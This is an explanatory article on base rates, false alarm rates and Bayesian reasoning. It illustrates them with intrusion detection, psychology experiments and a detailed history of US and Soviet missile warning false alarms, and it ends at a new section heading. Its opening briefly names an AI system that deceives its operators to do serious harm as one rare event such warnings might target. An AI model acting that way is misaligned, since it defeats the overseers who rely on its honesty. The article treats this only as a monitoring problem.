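# False Alarms and Base Rates in AI Early Warning of Rare Catastrophes

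## Base rates, false alarm rates and the error of ignoring them

An early warning system watches for a dangerous event and raises an alarm when its measurements look enough like that event. Some systems watch for things that happen every week, such as heavy rain. Others watch for events so rare that the people on duty may never see a real one, such as a nuclear missile attack or an AI system that deceives its operators to do serious harm. When the event is that rare, most alarms are false even if the detector makes very few mistakes.

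The base rate is how often the event occurs among the cases or time periods watched, before considering any alarm. If harmless cases outnumber real events a million to one, even a tiny error rate on the harmless cases can produce more false alarms than there are real events. Psychologists call it "base rate neglect" or the "base rate fallacy" when people judge an alarm without considering how rare the event is. The arithmetic holds regardless of what people believe, but psychologists still argue about how common the mistake is and what causes it.

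### The four outcomes

A case is a positive if the event is really present and a negative if it is absent. (Doctors call an alarm a "positive result", even though the alarm may be wrong.) A detector either raises an alarm or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for a detector that examines 100 million cases, of which 100 are real events.

| | Event present (positive) | Event absent (negative) | Total |
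|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 (true alarms) | 100,000 (false alarms) | 100,099 |
| No alarm | 1 (missed event) | 99,899,900 (correct silence) | 99,899,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,999,900 | 100,000,000 |

The bottom row gives the base rate, which is 100 in 100 million, or one in a million. Sensitivity is the share of real events that raise an alarm, here 99 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 100,000 out of 99,999,900, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real events, which the top row shows is only 99 out of 100,099, or about one in 1,000.

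Engineers can measure sensitivity and the false positive rate on any collection of known positives and negatives, in whatever proportion they like, but precision depends on that proportion. If they tested this detector on 100 positives and 100 negatives, more than 99% of its alarms would be real, even though the detector itself would be no better.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table, and it separates what the detector contributes from what the world contributes. Write E for the event, A for an alarm, and P(A | E) for the probability of an alarm given that the event is real. The rule applies both to the event and to its absence:

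P(E | A) = P(E) × P(A | E) / P(A)

P(not E | A) = P(not E) × P(A | not E) / P(A)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(A), the overall probability of an alarm, which is usually the hardest term to know:

P(E | A) / P(not E | A) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(A | E) / P(A | not E)]

The odds after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is if the event is real than if it is not. For a detector that either raises an alarm or stays silent, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. In the example, this is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. The odds before the alarm are 1 to 999,999, so the odds afterwards are 990 to 999,999, or roughly 1 to 1,010.

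An alarm from this detector is strong evidence, because it makes the event about a thousand times more probable. But the alarm is still almost certainly false, because the probability has risen only from one in a million to about one in a thousand. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the alarm as meaningless or to treat it as proof.

The formula also shows that improvement has to come mainly from a lower false positive rate. For half of all alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio would have to be about a million. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only from 990 to 1,000, whereas a tenfold cut in the false positive rate would raise it to 9,900. Because sensitivity can't exceed 100%, the false positive rate has to fall to about the base rate, one in a million, before an alarm is as likely to be true as false. Designers can usually lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, the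 score above which the detector sounds an alarm, but they lose some sensitivity.

The base rate depends on which cases reach the detector. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that never misses it but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. A person picked at random who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. But doctors mostly test people who already have symptoms. The disease is much more common among patients with a distinctive rash and a high fever, so those who test positive are much more likely to be ill.

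### Three quantities called "the false alarm rate"

Engineers, forecasters and scientists use "false alarm rate" for at least three different quantities. The first is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. The second is the false alarm frequency, the number of false alarms per day or year. The third is the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus the precision. These figures can give very different impressions of the same detector.

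A detector that checks its sensors once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If its false positive rate is one in a million, it raises about 0.53 false alarms a year, or roughly one every two years. If the event it watches for happens once in 1,000 years on average, and the detector never misses it, then 1,000 years would bring an average of about 526 false alarms and one real alarm. Only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real.

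Scientific American reports that Welsh police ran facial recognition software in Cardiff during the 2017 Champions League football final. The software scanned about 170,000 faces and flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, but 2,297 of those matches were wrong.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Once-a-minute detector | Cardiff, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | False alarms ÷ harmless cases | One in a million | About 1.4% |
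| False alarm frequency | False alarms ÷ time watched | About one every two years | 2,297 in one deployment |
| Share of alarms that are false | False alarms ÷ all alarms | About 99.8% | 93% |

The once-a-minute detector's false alarm rate is one in a million if the term means the share of checks that raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, but 99.8% if it means the share of alarms that are false.

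Converting the false positive rate to a false alarm frequency requires knowing how many decisions the detector makes. At one check per second instead of one per minute, the same false positive rate would mean about 32 false alarms a year. Converting that frequency to the share of alarms that are false requires the base rate. These conversions also treat every minute as a separate case, so a fault that lasts 20 minutes would count as 20 false positives, though the crew on duty would probably remember it as one false alarm.

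The confusion has also appeared in published work on weather forecasting. *False alarms and close calls*, an article on the accuracy of weather warnings, defines the false alarm rate as the fraction of forecast events that did not occur, and puts it at 0.76 for United States tornado warnings in 2003. This means that 76% of the warnings were false, not that forecasters issued a warning on 76% of calm days. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a correction in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, clarified among other things that its authors had earlier printed their two-by-two table in the reverse of the standard layout.

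Astronomers who search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from colliding stars and black holes, use "false alarm rate" to mean how often noise alone would produce a candidate signal like the one they saw. *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025) explains that this rate does not directly measure how likely a candidate is to be real, and that an estimate of that probability must also account for how often real signals arrive. Detectable collisions of two black holes and of two neutron stars occur at very different rates, so two candidates in *GWTC-3* (2021), a catalogue of detections by the LIGO and Virgo observatories, can have the same false alarm rate but different probabilities of being real.

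Base rates greatly affect how many false alarms are acceptable in practice. *Observational implications of lowering the LIGO-Virgo alert threshold* (2018) calculated how many false alarms astronomers could accept if neutron-star alerts were to have an average 50% chance of being real. The limit was 2 a year in the observatories' second observing run and 30 a year at the instruments' full design sensitivity, because better instruments detect more real collisions. Astronomers can calculate these limits because they have real events to count.

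### Axelsson's analysis of intrusion detection

In computer security, an intrusion detection system is software that searches a network's activity for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used the base rate of break-ins to calculate how few false positives such a system must produce for its alarms to deserve attention. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), added a comparison with detectors that other researchers had tested.

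He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. Such a site could produce about 1,000,000 audit records (logged actions) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and estimated that each would affect ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that break-ins leave in system logs. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

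If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the figure drops only to about 58%, even though it misses nearly a third of the attacks. But if it catches every intrusion and has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson therefore concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise attacks, limits what an intrusion detector can do. His requirement of about 1 in 100,000 follows from the base rate: with 2 intrusive records in every 100,000, a detector that wrongly flags many more than 2 in every 100,000 harmless records will produce many more false alarms than real ones.

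Axelsson also converted these rates into false alarms per day. He grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, with each intrusion filling one event. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then means one false alarm a day, and 1 in 1,000 means 100 a day. At the higher rate, at most two of the day's 102 alarms can be genuine, even though the detector makes only 100 mistakes in 100,000 events. He expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He advised comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to find, rather than with the number of false alarms that could have occurred.

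When Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results, he found that several systems had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. At those rates, between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms would be real. The systems that flagged any unusual behaviour did worst. Some systems that had learned the patterns of known attacks came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that these results would carry over to real networks. In the largest of the tests, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, the experimenters had varied the attacks between the training data and the final evaluation. He suspected that they had not varied the harmless background traffic, in which case the evaluation contained no new harmless activity that could set off false alarms.

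Axelsson's inputs were estimates, and he called the probabilities subjective. His model covers one kind of intrusion and uses a fixed unit of measurement. The choice of unit affects the result. If each intrusion's ten records were spread over ten different events, the base rate per event would be ten times higher, and the detector could tolerate a proportionally higher false positive rate. He added that nobody had proved the required rate unattainable. He expected the requirement to become stricter, though, because faster computers produce more records and he doubted that intrusions would increase as quickly. The base rate per record would then fall, and so would the required false positive rate.

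Even this careful author used "false alarm rate" in two ways. He defined it as the share of harmless activity that triggers an alarm, but by "a 50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms he meant the share of alarms that are false.

### Do people really ignore base rates?

The standard experiments began with Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told 85 people that a panel had written short personality sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it was 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One sketch described Jack, who was conservative and careful, had no interest in politics, and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

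The comparison doesn't require knowing how much a sketch reveals, because its likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. The odds that the two groups give should therefore differ by the ratio of their starting odds, (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4. If people in the group with few engineers gave Jack a 50% chance of being one, people in the other group should have said about 84%. Over the five sketches, the averages were 50% in the group with few engineers and 55% in the other.

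When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man drawn at random and gave no description of him, people correctly gave the base rates, 30% and 70%. When they described "Dick", a married man of high ability whom his colleagues liked, the median answer in both groups was 50%. The description contained nothing relevant to his profession, yet people given it ignored the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge an outcome's probability by representativeness, or how well the evidence resembles the outcome, which does not depend on how common the outcome is.

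Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, posed a similar question that is much closer to the case of an alarm. In a certain city 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green? The starting odds are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the resulting odds are 12 to 17, or a probability of 41%. In 100 such accidents the witness would say "Green" 29 times, 12 of them correctly and 17 of them about a Blue cab, so a report of "Green" is probably wrong even though the witness is right 80% of the time. The median answer was 80%, and 36% of the respondents gave exactly that figure. Only about 10% came close to 41%.

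Representativeness cannot easily explain this result, because a witness's statement, unlike a personality sketch, does not resemble anybody. Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore the less relevant information. According to Bar-Hillel (1980), information seems more relevant when it concerns the particular case or appears to be causally linked to it. To test the idea, she kept the numbers of the cab problem and changed the story. In the new version, one of two motors had caused 85% of a pumping station's past breakdowns, and an imperfect testing device pointed to the other motor. A record of breakdowns looks like a fact about the motor itself, and the median answer fell to 40%, almost exactly the correct figure.

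That success was uneven, however. Bar-Hillel ran five problems of this kind, with the same numbers but different stories, and the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. In three of the five, 80% was still the most common answer. Her explanation is partly right, but it does not predict how much weight people will give a base rate in a new setting.

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the finding. In his reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates to some degree, and they use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem is stated in frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the details of the case. Kahneman and Tversky's own results fit this description, since the gap between 50% and 55% was small but statistically significant. Koehler also objected to judging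 people by textbook problems, because few real decisions match their assumptions and real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. *Nuancing should not imply neglecting* (1996), a reply in the same journal, accepted the call for nuance but warned against treating the effects as "explained away".

Koehler's point about unreliable base rates applies fully to catastrophes, because nobody knows the yearly probability of a nuclear attack to within a factor of ten. This uncertainty has little effect on the share of alarms that are false. If the event that the once-a-minute detector is meant to detect happens once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. If it happens once in 10,000 years, about 0.02% are real. These shares differ a hundredfold, but in either case an alarm taken alone is very probably false. The uncertainty matters more for deciding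 how to respond, since a 2% chance of catastrophe may warrant a different response from a 0.02% chance.

### Counting instead of calculating

Much of the difficulty comes from how the numbers are presented. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a problem about breast cancer screening. In the percentage version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer get a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6% of women without it. The probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is therefore 7.8%, but in an earlier study that the paper cites, 95 out of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

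The same problem can be stated in whole numbers. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also get a positive mammogram. So 103 women have a positive mammogram, and 8 of them have cancer. The solver needs only two numbers, 8 and 95, and doesn't have to consider the base rate separately, because the counts already include it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call such counts natural frequencies.

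They gave 15 problems, including the cab problem, to 60 students who did not know Bayes' rule. In the usual layout, students answered 16% correctly with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. In a shorter layout that left out some intermediate steps, they answered 28% correctly with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Professionals benefit too, since Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians who worked with frequencies answered correctly 46% of the time.

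Later work confirmed that natural frequencies help, but found a smaller improvement. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. They found that many people who failed with natural frequencies had gone wrong after converting the counts back into percentages. Diagrams help further. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 6% of answers were correct with probabilities in plain text, 42% with frequencies in plain text, and 60% with frequencies in a tree diagram.

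Researchers disagree about why people reason better about base rates with counts than with probabilities. Some argue that human minds adapted to counting events as they occurred, others that counts simply make it easy to see which group is part of which. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, review both accounts and add that training improves performance with either format. They treat Bayesian reasoning as a learnable skill and counts as a useful aid for beginners.

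Designers of warning displays can easily give counts instead of probabilities. "In 1,000 years this detector will raise about 526 false alarms and one real one" is easier to use than a false positive rate of one in a million. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's ideal reasoner is an old physician who can remember 1,000 patients, ten of whom had the disease. The crew of a missile warning centre has no real attacks to remember. Every alarm in its records was false, so someone has to estimate how often a real one will occur.

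## What missile warning systems reported when no attack came

The fullest public record of missile alarms without an attack comes from the United States. Between 1977 and 1983, officers on watch held more than 18,000 conferences to check what their sensors and displays were showing, and none concerned a real attack. The number of false alarms in that period was about 18,000, about 1,000, or six, depending on what counts as a false alarm.

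### The American system in 1980

After two false alerts in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described a network of sensors, computers and command posts. Satellites watched for the infrared radiation of a burning missile motor, and ground radars were supposed to detect the missile itself a few minutes after launch. Radars in Greenland, England and Alaska watched for intercontinental missiles, while others covered the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Gulf of Mexico for missiles fired from submarines. A warning counted as confirmed only when both satellites and radars indicated an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology.

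The sensors sent data to four command posts. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. The other three were the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. They received data directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, the newest radars for detecting submarine attacks, but relied on NORAD's analysis for everything else. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of any submarine attack, one driven directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

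There was little time to compare the systems' reports. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at 25 to 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched missile at 9 to 12.

When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts conferred by telephone. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts compared what they saw until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first protective steps, such as preparing airborne command posts for take-off. A missile attack conference would bring in the President, but nobody had convened one by the time Marsh wrote. SAC's duty officer could also send bomber crews to their aircraft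 to start the engines without waiting for a conference.

### Six false alarms or a thousand

Marsh obtained yearly counts of these conferences from NORAD.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
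| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

In their Senate report, Hart and Goldwater give the same three numbers for 1979 as she does, and their counts for the first half of 1980 (2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats) fit within her totals for the year. Both sets of figures probably came from NORAD, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent counts would be.

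Most of the routine conferences were hardly alarms at all. Officers held them when a sensor picked up something that was plainly not a threat, or when someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor and it might give odd readings. The argument was over the next two columns. According to Marsh, two critics named Sennott and Crissey counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. They fed those counts into a model in which accidental war begins if a false alarm takes too long to resolve. Marsh followed NORAD and counted only threat assessment conferences. The critics' definition gives 999 false alarms in seven years, or about 143 a year, and hers gives fewer than one a year. (She rounded this to one a year when she estimated how often two independent sensors would raise false alarms at the same moment.)

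These are all false alarm frequencies. The share of alarms that were false is 100% under either definition, because no attack came. Readers can't calculate the false positive rate from the table because it omits the harmless signals that raised no alarm.

The two definitions give opposite trends. Conferences on possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983, while threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening a conference. But the criteria for threat assessment conferences had also changed, so their absence after 1980 partly reflects a stricter rule. By 1985, she wrote, NORAD's commander would probably not call one if the sensor site did not confirm the launch. Marsh could write that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, while in the same year the head of Congress's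 audit office, Bowsher (1985), testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that "false events have not stopped".

Some of the most alarming displays are missing from the routine counts. NORAD told the senators that a computer or communications fault sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it kept no records of these faults before June 1980. On 28 May 1980, for example, a display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles and one at the alternate command centre showed 9,000. Both cleared within seconds, and nobody called a conference.

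### Natural phenomena that looked like missiles

One of the first known false warnings came in October 1960, when the new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and the system reported a missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the people on duty quickly realized the report was false.

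Sunlight is the main nuisance for satellites because clouds reflect it brightly in the infrared. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explained in *False alarm, nuclear danger* how Soviet engineers tried to avoid it. The engineers put the satellites in long elliptical orbits and had them view the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of bright cloud. A filter could also restrict the detector to wavelengths at which a missile's exhaust glows and the atmosphere absorbs most sunlight. The drawback was a delay in detection, since the lower atmosphere hid the missile for the first minute or so of its flight.

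On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the Serpukhov-15 bunker, where the Soviet military monitored its warning satellites. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that the system reported one American missile, then others, until there were five. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight had glinted off high clouds. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, but he told them the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

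Forden and his co-authors suggest that the risk of such errors was one reason the Soviet Union added a second fleet of satellites in geostationary orbit. A single reflection is much less likely to cause false alarms in two satellites that look from different directions.

It is doubtful that Soviet leaders would have launched their missiles on warning alone, which is the assumption behind Petrov's fame as the man who saved the world. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that thousands of Soviet warheads were ready for use at short notice, but Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to survive an attack and retaliate. Russian experts also told Forden and his colleagues that their doctrine required detecting a massive attack before any launch.

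### Test data on the live display

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A test attack scenario had entered the live warning display. At first NORAD staff could not tell it from a real attack, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum, which William Odom, a White House military aide, forwarded to his superior with a cover note titled *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

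Within a minute, however, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that their direct lines from the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Brown wrote that the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way at eight minutes after the test data appeared.

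Ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off during the alert, though the President was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alert also reached the nuclear forces. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for them. But Forden and his colleagues describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had the best access to the facts and wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was also trying to reassure the President.

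How the simulation reached the display is still unclear. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the popular version, in which a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls this story a distortion. By its account, software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's new computers, and its output somehow passed into the regular warning display. The U.S. Space Force likewise describes a planned software test on an off-line backup system. After NORAD's own four-month inquiry, its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that the investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

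As a first remedy, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data entered the live system twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March a computer at a new radar, still being tested, treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test. The staff recognised both errors immediately and held missile display conferences, and no forces reacted. For the second test, they had warned all the participants 72 hours ahead and kept a telephone line open throughout.

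The lasting solution was to move software testing off the live warning system. NORAD spent $16 million on a separate testing facility that duplicated the Cheyenne Mountain computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### A faulty chip and a badly designed message

The false alerts that prompted the Senate investigation came from a computer component. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night of 3 June from the Senate report, declassified memoranda and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*. The sources differ by about a minute on some times.

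| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| About 02:29 | SAC's display clears; crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
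| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

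Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already hit their targets.

It is harder to explain why the duty officer then moved to a higher level of conference. Hart and Goldwater wrote that he did so to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction calls this explanation "way too generous", since NORAD had declared the information false nine minutes earlier. Brown told Carter that Pacific Command launched its airborne command post because of the upgrade to a threat assessment conference.

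NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the error. On the afternoon of 6 June the false data returned, and the new program did not identify them in time. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, even though everyone knew by then that the system was producing errors. This time the duty officers went no further than a missile display conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms. (The GAO later listed 6 June among the threat assessment conferences, apparently by mistake.) The conference lasted about two minutes, but SAC did not end its alert for another 13 minutes.

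Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that put NORAD's warnings into message form. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD was the only post with data from every sensor, but its own screens received their information by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts.

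This explanation is incomplete, because random 2s do not account for a display of 6 missiles or of 9,000. The National Security Archive quotes Brown telling Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. The message design was still faulty, because it let one broken component turn a line check into an attack warning. The GAO blamed the June failures on insufficient software checks of outgoing messages.

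The repairs dealt with both problems. NORAD changed the line check so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and added programs to verify that each outgoing message matched its input. It also installed a display of everything it sent to the other posts and an alarm that would sound whenever a real warning went out. The command posts kept special telephone circuits open at all times to identify false displays quickly. SAC had previously ordered its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors.

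The wider replacement of the computers went slowly. In 1982 the Defense Department promised new ones by 1987. In 1985 Bowsher told Congress that they would not be ready before 1992. He also said that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts could still produce different assessments from the same data.

The best-known anecdote about false alarms comes from these incidents. Robert Gates, later Defense Secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the President when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates's mention of exercise tapes fits November, but the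 hour and the numbers fit June, when the alarm began at 02:25 in Washington and the missile count jumped from 200 to 2,020. A memorandum that the National Security Archive published later also shows that Odom listened to the June conference. June is more likely, though Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story and may have merged the two nights.

### Real objects that were not an attack

Marsh wrote that the sensor site had no indication of a launch in any threat assessment conference from 1978 to 1980. The Senate report contradicts her on two of the six conferences, in which the sensors had detected real objects.

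On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit. The system reported it as a missile fired from a submarine and predicted where it would land. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A newer Pave Paws radar in California later replaced the Mount Hebo radar, but the GAO warned that such errors could recur because no system can be built to cover all exceptions.

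On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Launches from there were not unusual. But a warning system can at first only estimate where a missile is heading, so it shows the possible landing area as a spreading "fan". According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), the fan for one of these missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which led to a threat assessment conference. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, but it was wrongly interpreted as a threat.

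The Russian false alarm of 25 January 1995 began when Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Forden, Podvig and Postol compared its flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine missile. The rocket's third stage burned out below the radar's horizon, then coasted into view behind the rest of the rocket, at about the distance a Trident's discarded first stage would trail. The fourth stage matched the height and speed of a Trident's second stage, and the nose cone came off at about the same point in the flight as a Trident's would.

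Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, its path crossed the route that missiles from the American Midwest would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have set off high-altitude nuclear explosions to blind Russia's radars just before the main attack.

President Boris Yeltsin took part in assessing the alarm. Forden and his colleagues believe that Russia's satellites resolved it by showing no launches from the American missile fields. But the satellites did not cover the oceans where the Tridents were, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Russia has never released an official account, so much of this reconstruction is inferred from the physics. The warning system later deteriorated. By 2000 most of the satellites in elliptical orbits had failed or worn out, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated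 that the satellites could keep watch for no more than 17 hours a day.

### How close the incidents came to war

Hart and Goldwater were firm that the United States had not come close to launching its weapons in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but "the human part correctly evaluated it". They defended even the order to start the bombers' engines as a prudent way to help the aircraft survive, and noted that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on an attack. Brown had drawn the same lesson from the November 1979 incident, which he found reassuring on the whole. But after the third false display in two weeks, he told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and that the situation was "very serious", though he still trusted the human safeguards.

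Others in government were more worried. The GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and Bowsher later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said that false alerts were not rare, and he was disturbed by his colleagues' complacency about them.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that the good outcomes owed a lot to circumstances. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the false displays, or if relations with Moscow had been in crisis, officials might have launched the bombers or done worse. He also thought the military learned too little because it blamed cheap chips and careless individuals instead of its own design of the command system. Another critic, Bruce Blair, thought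 the United States weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation in the late 1970s, when it added to its war plans the option of launching its missiles while an attack was still in progress.

The record supports the senators on what happened and Sagan on how far it can be generalised. No American alarm reached a missile attack conference, and officers usually recognised the error within minutes. But in November 1979 and June 1980 they could check easily, because the fault lay in the computers and the sensors showed nothing. The rocket body of 1979 and the five "missiles" of 1983 were harder to check because the false report came from the sensors themselves. On 3 June 1980, NORAD reported within three minutes that nothing was wrong, yet the command posts took 32 minutes to close the incident, longer than an intercontinental missile needs to arrive. False alarms have also happened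 during a crisis, with several during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the National Security Archive.

The 2023 reconstruction concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". On 3 June the officers could see that their sensors showed no attack, but they kept working through their checklists, which didn't cover what to do when nobody trusted the display.

After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, setting off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

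## Confirmation by a second, independent sensor

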